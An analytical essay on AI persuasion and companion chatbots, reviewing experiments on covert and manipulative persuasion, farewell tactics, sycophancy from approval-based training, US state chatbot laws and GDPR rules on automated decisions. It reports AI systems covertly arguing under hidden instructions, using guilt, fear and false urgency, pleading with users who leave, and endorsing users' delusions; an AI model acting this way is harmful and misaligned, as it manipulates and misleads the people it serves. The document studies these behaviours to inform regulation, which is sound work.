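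We learn much less from these experiments about the kind of personalisation that looks most like manipulation. The models had people's ages and party loyalties, but no instructions to look for a debt or a recent bereavement and exploit it. Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people for future work. On this evidence, a ban on personalised political argument would remove only a small part of a chatbot's persuasive power. A rule against exploiting personal weaknesses has a better rationale, but these experiments provide little support for it.

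### From opinions to actions

Signing a petition takes more commitment than moving a slider. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform and pig welfare. The researchers told the models to get people to sign without revealing this aim, while a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address and submitted the form.

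The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, the conversation also led participants to give about eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots that changed the most minds also collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but a real relationship could go undetected with so few data points. With 15 points, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

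Two further results strengthen the evidence for a gap between opinions and actions. Instructing the model to argue with information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. Also, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. People who already agree with a petition can't agree much more, but they may not have signed it yet.

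Experiments that measure only opinions will miss this kind of mobilisation. A regulator who relied on them could judge a chatbot harmless even if it is very good at getting supporters to act. However, the actions in this study required little of participants, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation and acknowledge that such engagement may be hard to obtain outside a paid survey.

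### Manipulative tactics and their results

Petition campaigns are usually legitimate, and a chatbot can argue for one without manipulating anyone. Akbulut and colleagues tested how much manipulation adds to a chatbot's influence. They ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. All participants received one-sided material. About a third read it on cards, while the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as steering people into a riskier investment fund. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other half.

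The table gives the share of participants who changed sides, counting only those who initially opposed the position the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject | Cards | Model with hidden goal | Model with hidden goal and tactics | Odds ratio, tactics against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |

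In finance, 327 participants changed sides after talking to the model with manipulative instructions and 175 did not, so the odds of changing sides were 1.869. The odds for the cards were 153 to 282, or 0.543. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

Actions changed less than opinions. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative model staked bonus money on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. The share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to 40%. Donations to campaign groups rose by too little to rule out chance, and neither of the two health actions changed detectably.

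All these figures depend on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards were written as user reviews and worked better than the cards on other subjects, which may be why the model looks weak on health. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, participants in India were more willing to act than participants elsewhere, even though their existing views strengthened less.

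In the public policy conversations, manipulative cues were a poor guide to influence. A second language model searched the replies for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the first model changed the minds of almost the same share of people in both cases, 49% and 46%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

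One likely explanation is that both versions argued the same one-sided case. If most of the persuasion comes from the arguments, as the *Science* study suggests, the tactics would add little. Some tactics may also backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on other groups and attempts to cast doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the causation could run the other way. For example, a model may resort to guilt because the person is already resisting.

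Measurement error may hide part of any real relationship between tactics and influence. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Human judges also disagreed about many of the difficult cases. Still, the experiments give little reason to think that banning a list of tactics would greatly reduce a chatbot's influence. Process harm is the better argument for such a ban. The experiments did not test the emotional pressure that companion apps apply.

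### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all the experiments so far, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In ordinary use, an assistant has to wait for a subject to come up or raise it itself. Grok's "white genocide" claims were a blatant case of an assistant raising a subject itself. Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to find out what a more patient company could achieve by changing an assistant's instructions.

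The participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and their assistant ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to add, at most once per conversation, one or two sentences against the user's view of a basic income when the conversation touched on topics such as jobs, taxes or poverty. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income at the end.

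The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (SD), about half a point on a five-point scale, while the hidden instruction moved them by 0.034 SD, about a twentieth of a point. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden instruction's effect runs from about zero to 0.069 SD, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one twice the estimate.

The assistant had few openings to bring up a basic income. After five weeks, it had come up in conversations with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave all participants an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

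Users in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did, and as trying harder to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. These differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, but they suggest that a company can lose customers by persuading them covertly.

### Reach, exposure and strength

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone who had the covert assistant, including the 40% who never met the subject. If the instruction had no effect on those people, the whole shift came from the other 60%, and the average effect among them was:

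0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues make a stricter calculation that counts only people to whom the assistant argued the intended side on a basic income, because some mentions of the policy were hedged or failed to argue that side. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which leads to an estimate of 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136.

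On either calculation, the effect among people who encountered the argument was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only a small part of the gap. The rest probably arises because a passing remark is a weak form of argument. In the covert conversations that mentioned a basic income, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants with the most expected openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

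To estimate the effect on a whole electorate, one also has to know how many voters use the assistant:

average shift = reach × exposure × strength

Reach is the share of voters who use the system, exposure is the share of those users who encounter the argument, and strength is the average shift among those who do. The first row of the table below comes from the experiment. The reach figures in the other rows are assumptions chosen to show how the three factors combine.

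| Scenario | Reach | Exposure | Strength (SD) | Average shift (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert assistant that everyone uses | 100% | 60% | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Covert assistant that 30% of voters use | 30% | 60% | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| Open campaign chatbot that 2% of voters talk to | 2% | 100% | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| Open campaign chatbot that 10% of voters talk to | 10% | 100% | 0.36 | 0.036 |

A covert instruction in a popular assistant could thus have about the same total effect as an open campaign that reaches far fewer people. The last two rows probably overstate the open campaign's effect. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged, and their opinions are harder to change. Many might already support the campaign, although the petition experiments suggest that a conversation could still get supporters to act.

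For most subjects, 60% exposure is probably also too high. The researchers chose a basic income because it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work, and they added features to create openings for it. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on their platform. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. The share of users who raise the subject at least once in a campaign must be higher than these shares of conversations.

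The researchers also estimated the effect on an imaginary referendum, counting support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote for it and neutral or opposed answers as votes against. The hidden instruction shifted the vote by an estimated one percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, a small backlash, or a shift of nearly four points, which would decide many close votes. The experiment would have needed roughly seven times as many respondents to distinguish a true one-point shift from zero. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9.

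### Hidden instructions and open campaigns

Secrecy does not necessarily make persuasion weak. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested a different hidden instruction on 4,423 users. For half of them, the assistant argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, while the other half got a balanced account. Unlike in the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss the subject. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD, five times as much as in the main experiment, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. After about nine weeks the effect had almost disappeared. The model's aim was also hidden in the petition experiments and in the study where a model steered people between investment funds.

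Secret instructions are therefore likely to matter most in assistants that people consult about the subject in which the operator has an interest. A bank's investment adviser doesn't have to wait for customers to mention investments, so its exposure is close to 100%, and finance was the subject on which Gemini moved opinions most. A rule against secret instructions would prevent more measurable influence there than in a general-purpose assistant that occasionally remarks on a basic income. For the general-purpose assistant, the argument for a rule has to rest more on process harm or on the number of users.

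The field experiment may also understate how much a determined company could influence users, because the researchers gave the models a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train them to persuade. A company could push harder or across more subjects, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice. However, the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual in other ways, because most Americans have no settled view on a basic income and participants earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week.

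Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. In their experiment, however, the chatbot moved the imaginary vote by 21 points even though participants clearly recognised that it was trying to persuade them. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasted. If it faded at the rate the *Science* study found, about eight points would remain after a month.

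Telling people that a chatbot is being used to persuade them would probably help, but the short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested removed only about half of the persuasive effect. For open campaigning, requiring chatbots to be accurate and to disclose who is paying for them would give voters more useful information than just a statement that the chatbot is meant to change their minds.

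## Emotional attachment, flattery and vulnerable users

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments seem to have changed opinions mostly by making factual claims. A companion chatbot can influence its user without making any, because the user responds to it much as they would to a friend or partner. For example, a user might stay up late to comfort a sad character without weighing any argument, and a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with the conversation.

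Some people say goodbye to these systems. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for about 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "ttyl". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A farewell is useful to the operator because it signals that the user is about to leave, and the system can still reply before they do.

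### Three kinds of vulnerability

Lawmakers who want to protect vulnerable users have to decide what makes a user vulnerable. Some people are vulnerable because of a lasting trait, such as being a child or having an intellectual disability, and others because of a temporary state, such as grief or a mental health crisis. A product can also make someone vulnerable, when a person who was coping well comes to depend on it.

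A rule based on traits is the easiest to apply, because the operator can check them once, before the first conversation. The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities mostly works this way, since it refers to age, disability and social or economic situation. But a rule for under-18s doesn't protect a 45-year-old man whose wife died last month. The operator can recognise his grief only from what he writes, so rules about temporary states usually require the chatbot to detect signs of a crisis and respond.

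Dependence is harder to deal with because there is nothing to detect when a user signs up, and much of the harm has happened by the time the signs are clear. Lawmakers can restrict the features that produce dependence, for all users, or they can require operators to monitor each user over months.

Temporary vulnerability is not rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. The kinds of vulnerability also overlap. In conversations where people relied heavily on Claude, about a quarter of the users seemed to have no working support from anyone else, and most of the others seemed to have only partial support. A bereaved person with few friends may turn to a chatbot out of grief and still depend on it after the grief has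 eased.

### Why people stay after saying goodbye

In their audit of 1,200 farewells on companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues also sorted the manipulative replies by tactic. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that the character would suffer. In 13%, the character tried to hold the user back, for instance by grabbing their arm.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned Jessie's reply, after which participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

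| Reply to the farewell | Average stay (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Character grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

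The promise of "one more thing" had the largest effect. People who got it sent more than 14 times as many messages as people who got a neutral goodbye, which is the paper's headline number. The multiple is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the teaser kept people for another 82 seconds.

Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests short bursts of protest. Neither expected enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the replies prolong conversations. The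 explanations do fit what people wrote. In 250 of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" when the character grabbed their arm.

Guilt may matter more outside the laboratory. Participants had only just met Jessie, and people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met fifteen minutes ago. A further experiment found that the teaser worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, but neither is long enough to form an attachment. The researchers leave long-term use and use by teenagers to future work.

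As the last column of the table shows, the needy plea put people off the app, so a company that wants to keep its customers has some reason to drop it. The teaser kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit, so market pressure is unlikely to remove the most effective tactic. A ban on emotional appeals might not cover it. The participants were all adults, so the findings give no reason for a rule about farewells to protect only children.

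### Distorted beliefs in ordinary conversations

Companion apps are built around a relationship, but people also form attachments to general-purpose assistants. Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, studied a week of Claude conversations from December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations, so that no researcher read them. The models rated each conversation, from none to severe, for each of three ways it might leave the user less able to run their own life: it could distort their beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions.

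The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude usually agreed with a false belief that the user already held and asked it to endorse, and seldom invented one itself. The decisions that users handed over to Claude were often about their love lives. Some users asked Claude to write every line of their messages to a partner, sent the text unchanged and later wrote that "it wasn't me".

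The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so an average over all conversations understates the risk to people who ask about their private lives.

A rate of 0.076% can still produce a large count. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

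100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

These are conversations that could distort a belief, and one user with a delusion may have many of them a day, so the number of people may be smaller. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or 48,000 a day on the same assumption. They regard this as a minimum because users who come to harm may never mention it to the chatbot.

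Small classification errors matter a great deal because severe cases are so rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, so it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The figures also come from one company's assistant, and a companion app with a different design and users could have much higher rates.

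### How training on approval rewards agreement

Users liked many of the riskier conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got an above-average share of thumbs up. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. People can give a chatbot a low rating for harm they have noticed, but someone who has just become convinced of a conspiracy theory is likely to be grateful.

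This is a problem because developers use people's approval to train models. In a common method, people compare or rate answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to approve of agreement, the chatbot learns to agree without being instructed to. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

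A made-up example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose that users give a thumbs up to 80% of answers that endorse their mistake and 60% of answers that correct it. If a thumbs up is worth one point, endorsing earns 0.8 points on average and correcting earns 0.6, so training favours the endorsement. Now suppose that the developer adds *w* points for accuracy:

endorsing the mistake: 0.8

correcting the mistake: 0.6 + *w*

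Correction wins only if *w* is more than 0.2. A developer who gives user approval more weight without raising *w* can make an honest model sycophantic.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

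But training on preferences doesn't always make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into distorting beliefs or taking over decisions, and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as answers picked at random, so training with it would neither have encouraged the harmful behaviour nor removed it. A regulator could usefully ask a developer which signals it trains on and what it has done to counter the incentive to win users' approval.

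Users have difficulty noticing sycophancy. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students to find the faults in two machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did worse at the task. But they rated the chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The sample is small and the task unusual, but if the result holds more widely, regulators can't rely on complaints to find sycophantic products.

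### The benefits of companionship

Some people feel better after talking to an AI companion. Earlier work that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that these conversations reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. One dataset in that work comes from 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. The benefit may be greatest for people with few alternatives.

Attachment can also make a restriction painful. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reported something like grief. A law that took away a familiar character overnight could cause similar distress to thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, so any such law should give existing users time to adjust.

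It is unclear how far the benefit justifies the risk. A week is too short to show whether a companion helps people find human company or replaces it. Feeling heard is a poor measure of being helped, because a chatbot that endorses a user's delusion can also make that user feel heard. De Freitas and colleagues also cite research in which companion apps often gave inadequate or even harmful replies to the small share of users who disclosed a mental health crisis.

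However, the benefits don't seem to depend on the manipulative features. Flourish, the wellness app in the audit, offers companionship but didn't pressure any user to stay. The audit didn't measure whether its users were less lonely, but a plea at the end of a conversation seems unlikely to help them feel heard. Users would lose little from a rule against such pleas but much more from a ban on all simulated affection, so the ban needs stronger evidence of harm.

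### The common core of the US state laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws on companion chatbots that twelve US states had passed by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Ten add stricter duties for minors, which generally require providers to block sexual content and avoid features that reward longer use or discourage children from seeking an adult's help. Several of the twelve laws also forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals.

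The crisis procedures protect people of any age while they are in crisis, but the rules against dependence mostly protect minors. An adult who comes to depend on an AI companion therefore gets a reminder that it is software, and gets help only if they mention harming themselves.

The laws differ most in which products they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that behave like people and maintain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, including general-purpose assistants. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt narrow uses such as business software. The broad definition fits the evidence better, because Sharma and colleagues found people treating an ordinary assistant as a therapist or a romantic partner.

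Some states go further than the rest. Washington bars chatbots from telling any user that they are human, while several other states bar this only with minors. Oregon requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. Connecticut bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. That test is hard to meet because a language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user tries hard enough.

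### California's audits

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, dates from October 2025. It requires operators to publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content from users, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user periodically that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break, and must prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

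California added a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law, which OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

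The most unusual part of SB 1119 is its supervision of operators. They must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit of their compliance, according to *SB 1119* (2026) from GovBuddy, a bill tracker. They must also show how they tried to remove the risks they found. An audit can uncover problems that no single user would notice, such as a character that pleads with a third of the people who try to leave. But the audit reports are confidential, so parents won't be able to use them to compare products. California has also passed standards for independent AI auditors, DanvilleSanRamon reports. Another new law suspends AI chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years.

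### New York's twelve features

New York already had a companion law from 2025, under which companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts, as WSHU (2025) reported. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter one for minors, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), restricts twelve features:

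- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- asking about the user's emotions unprompted
- using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
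- other features simulating companionship, or deceptive to minors, that the attorney general adds by regulation
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy or isolation, or discouraging the user from seeking help
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- sexually explicit material

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

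The companion app's needy plea seems to break the first three rules at once. The rules were meant to cover such pleas. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the sponsor objected in a memo to chatbots that simulate sadness when children abandon them. The more effective "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harder to classify because it expresses no emotion and claims no relationship, and the rule on engagement applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail. The attorney general may have to cover such teasers by regulation.

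The limit on memory is the most direct attempt to prevent attachment, because it is difficult to form a friendship with a chatbot that forgets everything personal overnight. It could also make children harder to protect. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has stopped eating and on Thursday that she feels faint, a chatbot that can't use Monday's conversation may miss the connection. The text makes no exception for safety, whereas Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require providers to escalate their response when a user shows repeated signs of crisis.

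New York's definition of a companion covers any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. It exempts customer service, research help and similar tools only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so ChatGPT and its rivals would not be exempt. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a technology industry group's warning that teenagers could lose access to tutoring tools. The law bans twelve features rather than chatbots themselves, so a tutor with none of those features stays legal. But a company unsure whether its tutor complies may find it cheaper to turn teenagers away.

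### When does praise become flattery?

New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutor that tells a 14-year-old "well done" after a correct proof is accurate and encouraging. Saying it after a wrong proof is sycophantic, and saying it after every message is flattery even if the work is good.

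Bo and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only agreement with mistakes, which they could identify because they had planted them in the programs. An inspector could test for this kind of sycophancy in the same way, using questions with known answers. Poems and plans to leave school have no single correct answer, so the inspector could instead submit the same piece of work twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the assessments. A large difference would be good evidence of flattery, and nobody would have to decide how good the poem is.

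Excessive praise that is the same for everybody would pass that test, as would warmth that keeps a lonely child talking. Regulators will probably have to define flattery by its effect on the child's judgement, or give examples and accept that some cases will remain unclear. Because penalties are $25,000 per violation, companies would benefit more from examples published before the law takes effect than from a perfect definition published later.

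California deals with vagueness differently. It also forbids emotional manipulation but relies more on testing and auditing, according to Gluck's comparison of the two states in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies have to look for risks in their own products, including ones legislators didn't anticipate. A list like New York's is easier for outsiders to enforce, because anyone can open an account as a 15-year-old and check whether a character claims to have feelings. The two approaches would work well together, with a short list of clear bans and an audit for risks the list doesn't cover.

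### Age checks and unprotected adults

Laws that protect minors only when the company knows their age give the company a reason not to find out. Most of the twelve state laws reduce this incentive by also applying when the company had good grounds to realise that it was dealing with a child. In Colorado and Georgia, companies must also make a commercially reasonable attempt to estimate how old their users are, though in Georgia the effort need only match the risk that children could reach sexual content.

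New York instead gives operators a reason to check ages. An operator may offer the restricted features only if it has established by an approved method that the user is not a minor, so anyone whose age has not been checked gets the children's version. Operators may accept a ticked box as proof of age only from users who say they are under 18. They must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. In most cases, they must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards.

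Adults who refuse the age check lose some features but can still use the chatbot, which makes New York's rule milder than an age limit on the whole product. A teenager can get around the check by borrowing an older brother's account. People who talk to a chatbot about an abusive partner or a sexual problem have good reason to worry about proving who they are, even if the company promises to delete the proof.

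An age check does not help an adult in crisis, and passing it may leave them worse off. S9051B allows all twelve features, including the pleading, for a bereaved 45-year-old man once he has proved his age. New York's 2025 law still requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but it covers a narrower class of products.

Protecting adults from dependence would mean monitoring them. Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would require providers of human-like AI services to assess how dependent their users have become and to intervene when they find signs of addiction. Such monitoring could reach people whom age checks miss, but the provider would have to analyse intimate conversations over a long period and keep some record of each user's emotional state. A less scrupulous company could use the same record to choose which users to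 target.

A rule about how a chatbot may respond to a goodbye would apply to all users, so nobody would have to prove their age or have their moods tracked. An inspector can check it by running a few hundred test conversations, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Applying the rule to adults would meet stronger free-speech objections than limiting it to children, but it would restrict only what the chatbot does after a user says goodbye.

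## When an automated output counts as a decision about a person

A fraud score affects a benefit claimant only through the official who acts on it, so a law meant to protect the claimant has to define when a computer's output counts as a decision, or influences one enough for the law to apply. The EU, Colorado and California define this differently, so one law may cover a system that the others do not.

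### Scores, rankings, recommendations and decisions

A score, such as Rotterdam's fraud-risk score, is an estimate about one person. A ranking compares people, so a claimant can rise in it simply because other people's scores fell. A recommendation names an action, such as "investigate". A decision changes the person's situation, as when the city opens an investigation or the bank refuses a loan.

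A cut-off is enough to turn a score into a decision. A city could investigate everyone who scores above 0.7, say, and in a year when few claimants look suspicious it would investigate few of them. Rotterdam instead referred the top tenth of about 30,000 people:

30,000 × 0.10 = 3,000 people

A rule like that selects 3,000 people even if nobody has cheated. The model ranks people, but officials choose what proportion to select, and they may base that on how many investigators they employ.

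Officials can also let the model decide without meaning to. A caseworker may see only the files that the model ranked first, or may need a supervisor's permission to depart from the ranking. The ranking then largely determines the outcome, even though a human signs the letter.

### The word "solely" in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The preamble's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

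The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so any company could avoid it if one click by an employee were enough to make a decision partly human. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, token involvement is therefore not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed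 over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had checked the allegations, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

Outsiders have difficulty proving that a review was a formality. One clue is the time spent on each case. A reviewer who clears 240 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of two minutes for each. A low share of overruled outputs is a weaker clue, because reviewers would also have little to overrule if the system were very accurate. Both figures are in the organisation's records, which the person affected can't see. Even a sincere reviewer may miss errors, but the test under Article 22 is whether a person really made the decision.

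### When a credit score is itself a decision

Another way around Article 22 is to split the work between two companies. One calculates a score and says it decides nothing, while the other makes the decision and says a human was involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to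 take further action, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice split Article 22 into three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, since it was profiling by computer.
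- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led the lender to refuse in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

A credit agency's score counts as an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. The agency would not have to explain its score, because it would not count as having made a decision. The lender would have to answer for the refusal, but generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had produced it. Treating the score as a decision places the duties on the agency, which has the information.

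The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal, since one of the exceptions may apply. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

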